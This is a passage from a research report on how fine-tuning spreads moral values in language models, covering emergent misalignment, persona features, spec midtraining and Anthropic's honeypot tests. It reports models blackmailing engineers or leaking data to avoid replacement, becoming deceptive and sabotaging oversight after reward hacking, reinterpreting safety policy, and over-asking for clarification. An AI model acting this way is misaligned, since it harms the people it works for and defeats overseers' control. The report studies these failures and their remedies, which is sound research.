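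Zhu and Lazar object that a good answer doesn't mention everything relevant. For a fairer comparison, they gave models the philosophers' task of listing what is relevant in each of 100 dilemmas. They then measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

| Model | Coverage by its ordinary answer | Coverage by the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
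| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The philosophers' lists had faults too. The benchmark's rules require each point to be something that most good answers would include, but 44% of the points were too specific. When language models rewrote these, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. The philosophers also missed over twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of theirs. Many of the points the philosophers missed were about presenting the dilemma fairly or giving practical advice, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some people wouldn't count these as moral considerations.

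This is good evidence that the low scores came partly from the test, and that models can identify much more of what matters than they include in their answers. It is weaker evidence that they reason well. A model with three billion weights wrote lists nearly as well as vastly larger models, so the task may be too easy to tell good reasoners from poor ones. Making a point more general also makes it easier to satisfy. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that such lists can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the considerations, and that a model could do well on them and still fail when it has to work out what matters on its own. They cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' verdicts by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

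The inconsistent verdicts are compatible with this more favourable picture, because a model may identify confidence, power and need as relevant to the father's request and still weigh them differently when their order changes.

### Finding what matters among other details

A typical dilemma in tests of models' moral competence includes the facts that matter and leaves out most of the rest. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models in *Beyond Verdicts*. About a third tested whether models attend to the relevant features of a case, but only one gave models raw information from which to extract those features.

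*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments suggesting that the editing makes a difference. In the first, six models and a group of laypeople analysed 12 published dilemmas. Nearly 600 other people compared pairs of these analyses without being told who wrote them, and judged, among other things, which better identified the morally relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new stories, with morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts left among irrelevant ones.

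Each model's result is a coefficient β, with laypeople set at zero. The estimated chance that a judge prefers the model's analysis to a layperson's is 1/(1 + e^−β).

| Model | Published dilemmas | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
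| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models beat laypeople on the published dilemmas, but none did on the new stories. The models still did about as well as people at connecting features with reasons and reaching a clear conclusion. That resembles the gap between retrieval and mapping, since the models could use a relevant fact but were worse at picking one out.

These are small differences between old models, and the laypeople had an advantage because the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each story. Professional philosophers did no better than laypeople in the second experiment, so the judges may not have been able to recognize a better analysis. The published dilemmas may also have been in the models' training data, which could explain the drop just as well as the irrelevant details do. To separate the two explanations, researchers could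 give current models the same new stories twice, once with only the relevant facts and once with the irrelevant details included.

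## How training on one value changes others

Most tests of analogy and moral judgement put the cases in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the training cases affect a model only through its weights. When the father's agent asks the household model for the daughter's message, the patient conversations aren't in the prompt, but the weight changes they caused can still affect the response. Whether those changes help the daughter depends on how fine-tuning on some cases affects a model's behaviour in new ones.

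### Examples and rules

Psychologists distinguish two ways a learner can extend what it knows to new cases. In exemplar-based generalization, it compares each new case with stored examples on all their features and responds as it did to the closest ones. In rule-based generalization, it applies a rule that depends on only a few features.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used a simple test to distinguish the two. The learner gets three of the four combinations of two features and has to guess the fourth. Their cases were abstract, but a version about secrets would run like this:

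| | Medical information | Bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Told in confidence | Decline | Decline |
| Already public | ? | Share |

In the three known cases, the outcome depends only on whether the information is secret, so a learner that uses a rule will share a diagnosis that the patient has posted online. A learner that compares examples will decline about half the time, because the posted diagnosis has one feature in common with the secret diagnosis and one with the public bank details.

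Small networks that learned the cases during training followed the rule every time. When Chan and colleagues put the cases in the prompt instead, similar networks split their answers evenly, as if comparing examples. A language model with 70 billion weights partly followed rules from its prompt, while one with a billion hardly did. The researchers didn't test how the large model generalizes from cases learned during training, because that would have required retraining it on data they controlled.

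The results are different for irregular patterns. English commonly turns adjectives into nouns by adding -ity or -ness, with no firm rule for choosing between them. "Available" becomes "availability" and "selfish" becomes "selfishness", but adjectives ending in -ive and -ous can take either suffix. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) invented 200 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked which noun GPT-J preferred for each. GPT-J is an old model whose training text is public, so the researchers could fit two simpler programs to words from that text. One program derives rules, and the other compares a new adjective with similar-sounding ones it has stored.

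Both programs predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for adjectives ending in -able and -ish, so its regular behaviour there isn't evidence that it uses a rule. For the irregular adjectives, the example-based program did best, as long as it counted every occurrence of a word. It matched GPT-J on 70.3% of the -ous words, compared with 65.7% for the better set of rules. On the -ive words it matched 68.8%, compared with 66.2%, a difference that could be chance. The invented word "pepulative" shows how the programs differ. The most reliable rule for words ending in -tive adds -ity, which gives "pepulativity". But GPT-J follows the similar word "manipulative" and chooses "pepulativeness". In the training text, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

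GPT-J was also more confident about nouns that were common in its training text than about rare ones, even for the most regular adjectives. Applying a rule doesn't require remembering individual words, so frequency shouldn't matter if GPT-J used one. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that it handles none of these adjectives by rule. The frequency effect is evidence against a strict rule, but a network that combined a rule with memories of common words might behave in much the same way.

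These findings conflict less than they seem to. Chan and colleagues gave their networks clean data in which one feature always determined the answer, and English suffixes have no such feature. In the patient conversations, several features each determine the answer, so the medical, consent and power rules all fit.

In the word study, the 22 English speakers who judged the same invented words as GPT-J seemed to go by how many different words follow a pattern, whereas GPT-J went by how often each word occurs. If values spread in GPT-J's way, a developer's thousand nearly identical conversations about employers would each add to the effect of training, while a handful about tenants or pupils would add little. The study uses "analogy" in the narrow sense of surface similarity, since the stored words are neighbours because they sound alike. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-J matches relations.

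### When fine-tuning spreads too little

Models can also fail to learn consequences of their fine-tuning data that seem obvious. Lampinen and colleagues gave models invented facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. They also used an older set of facts about fictional celebrities. A model fine-tuned on sentences that put each name before its description almost never produced the name when given the description. With the same sentences in its prompt, it was nearly always right.

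Fine-tuned models did manage some reversals when a fact was part of a larger set of related facts about made-up animals and objects. Neither method helped much with a category when the data included only the larger category it belonged to. Fine-tuning worked much better when a model first worked out consequences of the facts in its prompt and the researchers added those consequences to the training data.

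Roles reverse in moral cases too. When the daughter's agent asks for one of her father's messages, the person who asked before now has the secret. The household model might correctly explain what the patient conversations imply for this request when they are in its prompt, yet fail to act on it after being fine-tuned on them. Lampinen and colleagues tested facts and a made-up mathematical procedure, so it is a guess that values behave the same way.

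### Forty-nine values measured against sixty-six

Liu and colleagues directly measured how training on one value changes others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, ranging from avoiding padding to being honest and considerate toward people other than the user. They trained four models on one value at a time. The models came from two families and had between 7 and 32 billion weights.

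In one training method, the model imitated 5,000 responses that followed a given value. In the other, it learned to prefer the response that followed the value better in each of 4,000 pairs. Public data contained enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the 66 values, so the main comparison covers how training on each of those 49 affected all 66.

Every test scenario sets two values against each other, so a response has to favour one of them. A judge model scores how well the response follows a given value, and the average over all scenarios involving that value is the model's adherence to it, from 0 to 1. Let *a* be the adherence to value *v₂* before training on value *v₁*, and *a′* the adherence afterwards. The generalization score is

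G(*v₁*, *v₂*) = (*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if *a′* ≥ *a*,

G(*v₁*, *v₂*) = (*a′* − *a*) / *a* if *a′* < *a*.

A positive G is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved, and a negative G is the share of the original adherence that was lost. Suppose training on frank feedback raises a model's adherence to considerateness from 0.60 to 0.70. The largest possible gain was 0.40, so G = 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If adherence fell to 0.45 instead, G would be −0.15/0.60 = −0.25.

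Training on a value produced an average score of 0.26 to 0.42 for that value, depending on the model and the method. The side effects on other values were large by comparison. In one of the smaller models, trained on pairs, the trained value scored 0.33 on average, while the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. The worst score was −0.79. Some of these losses come from the test itself, which forces a choice between two values, so one can't gain unless the other loses.

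Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the scores without doing the training. They first used a program that measures how similar texts are in meaning to compare the one-line descriptions of the values. The program's ranking of the pairs and the ranking by G had a correlation of only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

Measures based on the model's internal activity did much better, and the best reached a correlation of 0.45. For each value, the researchers had the model write responses that followed it and responses that went against it. They averaged the model's activity over each set and subtracted one average from the other, which gave each value a list of numbers, or vector. Two values count as alike if their vectors point in similar directions.

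No measure of similarity between values can perfectly predict how much training on one changes another, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training aren't. For example, training on frankness may change tact more than training on tact changes frankness. This asymmetry limits the correlation to about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 is therefore useful, but it leaves most of the variation in side effects unexplained.

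Wording may still matter. The text-comparison program's predictions improved substantially when Liu and colleagues gave it the responses themselves instead of the descriptions, though they were still worse than predictions based on activity. A label such as "considerate" apparently contains little information about what a model does when it follows the value. The low figure of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence against the prediction that trained values spread first to cases that look like the training cases. Testing that prediction would require comparing the training conversations with the test scenarios.

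The side effects followed much the same pattern in all four models. The score tables of models trained with the same method had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, compared with only 0.58 to 0.69 when the methods differed, even within a single model. For these models, the side effects seem to depend more on the training method than on the model. However, all the models learned from the same examples within each method, which could account for part of the agreement.

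### Values that hold together

Developers train a model on many values at once, and testing every combination would take too long. Liu and colleagues therefore checked whether their measure could identify combinations that work well together. They drew 64 sets of six values, trained a separate copy of one model on each set, and defined a set's coherence as the average similarity between its values.

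To test how firmly a copy held its values, the researchers inserted a reply that went against them into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user say "Tell me more". Some copies returned to their values, and others kept going against them. Copies trained on more coherent sets of values returned more often, with a correlation of 0.43 between coherence and robustness. Coherence based on the descriptions didn't reliably predict robustness (the correlation was 0.12, which could be chance).

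A set of values can be coherent because the values support one another or because they are nearly identical. A developer who chose values only for their coherence could end up with a robust model with a very narrow range of values. Real specifications also contain values that are supposed to conflict, such as confidentiality and preventing harm.

The researchers also used internal activity to sort 266 values, which an earlier study had found in conversations with Claude, into four groups:

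- attunement, which covers support for users' emotional growth and relationships
- rigour, which covers careful reasoning and good work
- stewardship, which covers the welfare of society and of third parties
- integrity, which covers professional norms and intellectual honesty

Values in the same group tended to have similar side effects in training, more so than values grouped by two earlier classifications. But the groups have no obvious boundaries. When the researchers repeated the sorting with another model, the agreement between the two sets of groups was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. The two models' similarity scores for pairs of values were much closer, with a correlation of 0.82.

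### Similar activity is not a relational match

It is tempting to read the correlation of 0.45 as evidence that values spread by analogy. The measure behind it can't establish that. Liu and colleagues compare two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u₁v₁* + *u₂v₂* + … + *uₙvₙ*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The numerator is the same kind of sum that MAC/FAC uses in its quick first search, which ignores who did what to whom. The denominator only corrects for the size of the lists. The calculation doesn't pair the patient with the daughter or the employer with the father.

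The numbers might still reflect relations, because they come from a model that has processed whole responses. But they might also reflect tone, topic or refusal. Similarly, activity in Mondorf and colleagues' grid puzzles followed the required action more closely than the concept.

The consent rule and the power rule would probably look very similar on this measure because they recommend the same response in most cases people would write. They differ when the daughter's agent asks for her father's message, but an average over hundreds of responses could easily hide that difference. A better test would swap the people's roles while keeping the wording almost the same, then check whether the model's activity changes for the power rule but not for the consent rule.

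### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Emergent misalignment is a dramatic example of narrow training changing a model's behavior more broadly. After Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the models sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but only 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

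Training a model on bad advice, like training it on bad code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misbehaviour than training on absurd ones.

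Wang and colleagues found that misbehaviour spread even when a model had no malicious text to copy. They used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers that it produced itself. The reward was a single number, so the model could not have absorbed a malicious style from it, as earlier models might have from examples that another model was instructed to get wrong. They also found that rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not malicious in general. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misbehaviour.

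### What kind of character would do this?

A popular explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this explanation in detail and credits the idea to earlier writers. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by and about all sorts of people, so it has to predict how each of them would behave. Later training makes the helpful assistant the character it usually plays. Each further training example is then evidence about what this assistant is like.

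Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes the idea more precise:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds are 99 to 1 that the assistant is honest rather than malicious. An honest programmer leaves an unrequested security hole in 1 program out of 100, and a malicious one in 1 out of 2. One insecure example multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.5, or 1/50, reducing them to about 2 to 1. After a second example, the odds are about 25 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. A malicious character also differs from an honest one in its views on other subjects, such as dictators, so the change appears in conversations unrelated to code.

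If the user asked for insecure code, an honest programmer would write it too, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1. This fits the finding that models trained on the same code don't become broadly misaligned when the training prompts ask for it. Some developers now deliberately add such requests to training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting.

Reinforcement learning can select among characters in a way that resembles Bayesian updating, though training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded their small model for correct answers to A-labelled questions, but not for giving a name. The share of responses that began "I am Alice" still rose from about half to nearly all. They had built Alice and Bob into the model beforehand, so the experiment shows only that such selection is possible.

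The character explanation doesn't settle which value the household model learned. A discreet nurse, a records clerk who knows the medical privacy rules and a union representative would all refuse the employer. The nurse would probably protect the daughter's message as well, the clerk might see no reason to, and the union representative might side with the daughter even when she asks for her father's message. Developers may find it easier to choose a character than to list every case, but the patient conversations alone fit all three characters.

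### Signs of a character inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the character in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates that activity into many features, and searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on bad advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes one of these as especially active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

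*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the claim that the characters come from pretraining.

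A more demanding test is to identify the character before any harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports such a test on a model with 14 billion weights. The model processed identical responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, so the difference in its activity reflected the speaker's described character. The differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine. Removing this shared part of the activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made no difference.

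This is good evidence that the shared part is needed for the misbehaviour to spread. It is less clear that the shared part is only a character, because removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The same experiments failed to reproduce the effect of intent on behaviour. Models trained on insecure code misbehaved in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers, and those trained on the same code presented as teaching material misbehaved in 4.5% to 8.0%. Intent affected the first training step in the expected direction, but only slightly.

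### Which findings separate characters from analogy

Some of the changes in other values that researchers attribute to a character could equally come from the model matching relations between cases. The table gives this report's own interpretation of the main findings.

| Finding | Could shared relations explain it? | Could a character explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice about cars leads to bad advice about money | Yes, since both harm someone who relies on the adviser | Yes |
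| Insecure code does little damage if the user requested it | Yes, since nobody is deceived | Yes |
| The same amount of bad data spreads further when it covers four subjects | Yes, since varied cases reveal what they share | Yes, since it is stronger evidence about the character |
| Insecure code leads to praise for dictators | Only by a very loose match | Yes |
| Old-fashioned bird names lead to a claim that the United States has 38 states | No | Yes |
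| Number lists from a misaligned model lead to misalignment | No | Not obviously |

The second finding is the evidence people most often cite for the character explanation. It counts strongly against surface similarity, because the code hardly changes. But a request for insecure code also changes what the user wants from the assistant, and structure mapping depends on relations of that kind.

Marks and colleagues describe better evidence in models that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. An archaic bird name and a nineteenth-century count of U.S. states have no relational structure in common. They are connected by the kind of person who would write both, or possibly just by both occurring in old books. A network could learn that they occur in the same books without representing any character.

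The number lists are a problem for both explanations. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A person reading those sequences would see no sign of bad character, so at least some of the spread follows connections that people would not notice by judging similarity or character.

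One proposal in the survey in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* explains emergent misalignment without characters. It holds that features of the network's activity lie close together if they often occurred together in pretraining, and that training on one also affects its neighbours. Emergent misalignment would then depend on similarity, but similarity based on association rather than relations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* accepts that training shifts the model towards darker characters but argues that its representation of characters also partly collapses.

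The spread is uneven too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions bring out much more misbehaviour than others, and that the model's activity on a question before the harmful training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A harmful character could itself produce uneven behaviour, since even a villain may give good advice on some subjects. But Zhang and colleagues also found that training shifted activity in similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions, as one would expect if similarity between cases matters as well.

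An experiment could better separate the effects of relations and character by changing the character while keeping the relations the same. Researchers could write two versions of the patient conversations with identical requests and refusals, one in the voice of a kind nurse and the other in the voice of a clerk who enjoys saying no, and train a model on each. If the models generalize from the relations, both should treat the daughter's message alike. If they generalize from the character, the model trained on the clerk's version might refuse to give the daughter her own message, and it should also be less helpful with requests that involve no secrets.

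## Teaching the reasons along with the examples

A discreet nurse and a records clerk would both refuse the employer, so the patient conversations alone can't teach a model which one to imitate. A developer could add an explanation of why the model should refuse. The studies of human learning suggested that a stated reason should help a model extend a trained value to new cases, and that varied examples with a common structure should help too. In 2026 several teams trained models on explanations as well as examples, and their results bear on both predictions.

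### What the developers write down

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis behind this approach, which is that a model can work out what to do in cases a rule doesn't cover if it understands why the rule exists. The opposing view is that a longer list of explicit rules covers more situations, and that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar ones.

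In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organize the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

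This brings OpenAI closer to Anthropic, but perhaps not by much. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the five values as principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's focus on character and virtue. OpenAI has a reason for holding back. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the revision, the company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one for models to pursue autonomously. If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone.

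The revised Spec, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, warns models against following instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's. The household model would make the first mistake if it sent the daughter's message because the father's agent had asked for it in the proper form. It would make the second if it decided on its own that she would be better off once her father knew.

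Mowshowitz's main complaint is that in many of the Spec's new examples, several reasons lead to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. The patient conversations have the same fault because the rules that apply to them agree.

A document also affects a model only through training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI concedes its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and is looking for training methods that would help them internalize its principles.

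### One set of cheeses, two values

Li and colleagues add a training stage called model spec midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on a large, varied set of synthetic documents that discuss its spec, covering both what the model should do and why. It then trains on example conversations as usual.

To test whether the documents affect what a model learns from the examples, the researchers chose examples that fit more than one explanation. The conversations express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might like affordable things, or American things, or just these cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first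 spec and another copy on documents about the second. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

The same design would work for confidentiality. One copy of the household model could read that people should control what happens to the things they confide, and another that private information gives powerful people leverage over others. Both would then train on the patient conversations. If the cheese result carried over, when the daughter's agent asked for one of her father's messages, the first copy would ask the father and the second would send the message.

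The two cheese specs had the same form, and neither described a better-behaved AI than the other, so better writing or nobler role models can't explain why the copies developed different preferences. But the documents might have taught each value directly. A model that repeatedly reads that it likes affordable things may choose cheap art even if it never learns about cheese.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two effects. Let T be how strongly a model shows a value after a given combination of training. They calculated

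interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model prefers the cheaper item 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% after the cheese conversations, 60% after the documents and 80% after both. The documents alone add 20 points and the conversations alone add 5, so if the effects simply added up, the model trained on both would reach 65%. The interaction is the remaining 15 points, or 0.15. A positive interaction means that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations.

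Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, following the original method as closely as the available data and code allowed.

| Model | Interaction, affordability | Interaction, America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 (could be chance) | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 0.12 | 0.04 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.01 (could be chance) | 0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 (could be chance) | 0.02 (could be chance) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20 | 0.01 (could be chance) |
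| Granite | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Six of the 12 interactions are clearly positive, and no model has a large interaction for both values. In three of the models, the copies trained on text about America were more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences between models may not mean much.

How the model learned the value matters for the comparison with human learning, though a developer might not care as long as the household model protects the daughter's message. Gick and Holyoak's students gained little from a stated principle with one story and a lot with two, because the principle helped them see what the stories shared. A model that used explanations in this way would show a positive interaction between explanations and examples. The cheese results suggest that this happens sometimes, and that models often learn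 the value from the documents alone.

### Agents that are about to lose their jobs

Preferences about cheese don't conflict with anything else a model is trying to do, so Li and colleagues also used a test in which a model handles a company's email as an agent. The model learns from the emails that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. Its training examples were much simpler conversations in which a user sent one message and the model replied, with no emails to search and nothing at stake for it.

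For this test, the researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

| Training | Misaligned acts, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned acts, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
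| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same kind of examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents alone did not come close to these last figures, but training on them first reduced the number of examples needed. Qwen2.5 reached the same result with about a fortieth as many examples, and Qwen3 with written-out reasoning needed about a tenth as many. With up to 80,000 examples, the documents stopped making a difference for Qwen3 because its results were close to zero with or without them.

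Training can give a model reasons through examples as well as through documents. In Qwen3, the reasons had most of their effect through the examples. In Qwen2.5, examples with reasoning had much less effect unless the model was trained on the documents first. The experiment doesn't show why the two models differed.

These models were also already assistants before this training, unlike the cheese models. In a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the cheese documents went into models with no chat training, which had not yet learned an identity. The team used existing assistants for the email test to find out whether the method could repair them. The result holds up in one respect, since Baines and colleagues got nearly the same rates when they ran the test on the models that Li's team had released.

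### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Li and colleagues then tested the disagreement about rules and values directly. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third broke each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training text for all three.

Both additions reduced misaligned acts compared with the rules alone. They differed most clearly in policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting its own safety policy to justify something harmful.

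| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A household model with the bare rule "keep confidences safe" might send the daughter's message to her father on the grounds that he can keep it safest. That reading is harder to justify if the spec also explains that people stop confiding when their secrets reach the person they were hiding them from. Adding the subrule "this includes parents" would also rule out that reading, but the author would have to think of parents in advance.

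This result is decent support for the prediction about reasons. It also supports a version of the prediction about variety, since subrules work somewhat like extra cases under the same heading. Anthropic and OpenAI could each cite it, and a developer could write both reasons and subrules.

Documents teach a rule less well when the accompanying examples don't demonstrate it. Baines and colleagues invented a shipping business in which a model assigns trading runs to crews under a charter. Models read documents about all seven clauses, then example assignments that required only five. On the other two, the largest model followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had read unrelated documents. A smaller model did so 37% of the time, compared with 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

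Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining generalizes weakly to behaviour that developers can't demonstrate. That is fair for rules like the charter's, but the charter is a poor test of explained values. It has clauses such as "if tied, the crew with more deferrals this quarter", which a reader couldn't derive from the other six however well they understood them. The documents give the clerks one overriding aim, to apply the charter exactly. The charter is therefore closer to the bare rules in Li's comparison than to the rules with reasons.

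### Giving advice instead of resisting temptation

Anthropic had a practical reason to study such methods, because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Its study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three honeypots, test scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

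The obvious remedy was to train on refusals in situations like the test. The team generated tens of thousands of such scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation. For a second version, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and respect established norms, and removed these instructions before training. In the new responses, the model refused just as firmly but gave more thought to the ethics of the choice.

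In the most efficient training set, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. For example, one user who protects a power grid from hackers wants to let automated defences act without waiting for human approval. The model declines to choose a threshold for this, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up their approval.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Misaligned acts |
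|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Refusals in situations like the test, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same situations, with more ethical reasoning, 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same situations, with more ethical reasoning, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. It also produced the best results on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the imitation honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

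In structure-mapping terms, this is far transfer. A user who could reach a reasonable goal by getting around a safeguard corresponds to an agent that could keep its job by blackmail. The goal, temptation and rule are related in similar ways, but the setting differs and the model now acts instead of giving advice. Models fine-tuned on Lampinen and colleagues' invented facts showed no comparable transfer, and often failed to infer the reverse of a fact. But the advice also contained far more explanation than those facts did.

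The 12-percentage-point difference between 15% and 3% comes from comparing responses with some ethical reasoning to responses with a lot of it, because the plain refusals also included reasons. In one that the team published, an agent that inspects fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The extra instructions may also have improved the responses in other ways, so the difference may not be due entirely to the added reasoning.

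### What the rewriting added

To produce each piece of advice, Claude wrote a scenario, revised it to sound more realistic, answered the user, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on advice produced without one of the two revisions. Without the scenario revision, the rate of misaligned acts rose from about 1% to 2%, which could be chance. Without the answer revision, it rose to 19%, close to the rate with no extra training.

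So dilemmas about other people are not enough to teach the lesson. The unrewritten answers barely helped, even though they responded to the same sort of dilemmas and Claude had written them under instructions to follow the constitution. Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026 and also found that critique and rewriting mattered most. Its researchers advise teams with small budgets to save their best model for that step.

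Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can change its verdict, reasons and tone all at once, so it is hard to tell from this result whether the reasons mattered or only other aspects of quality did. A cleaner experiment would rewrite the same answers twice, once to improve everything except the reasons and once to add only the reasons.

Another change to Anthropic's training helped without adding any reasons. For reinforcement learning, the team used ordinary conversations in which users made harmful requests, and it added definitions of tools the model could call, such as a tool for searching files. The model never needed the tools, and the users' messages stayed the same. The model's behaviour in the honeypots improved slightly faster, and the difference was statistically significant.

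Kutasov and colleagues present this as a benefit of variety, but it could equally come from surface similarity, since the honeypots involve tools and the old conversations didn't. The team also made the system prompts (the standing instructions before a conversation) longer and more varied, so we can't attribute the whole benefit to the tools. Either way, some of the household model's patient conversations should contain calendars, budgets and requests from other agents.

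The responses in the examples have to vary too. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote many examples in which it rightly asked. The model began to ask for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?", because the examples, though each was sensible, together taught it always to ask. Similarly, a household model trained only on examples where it was right to ask for consent might ask the daughter's permission before telling her father what time dinner is.

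### Stories about good AIs

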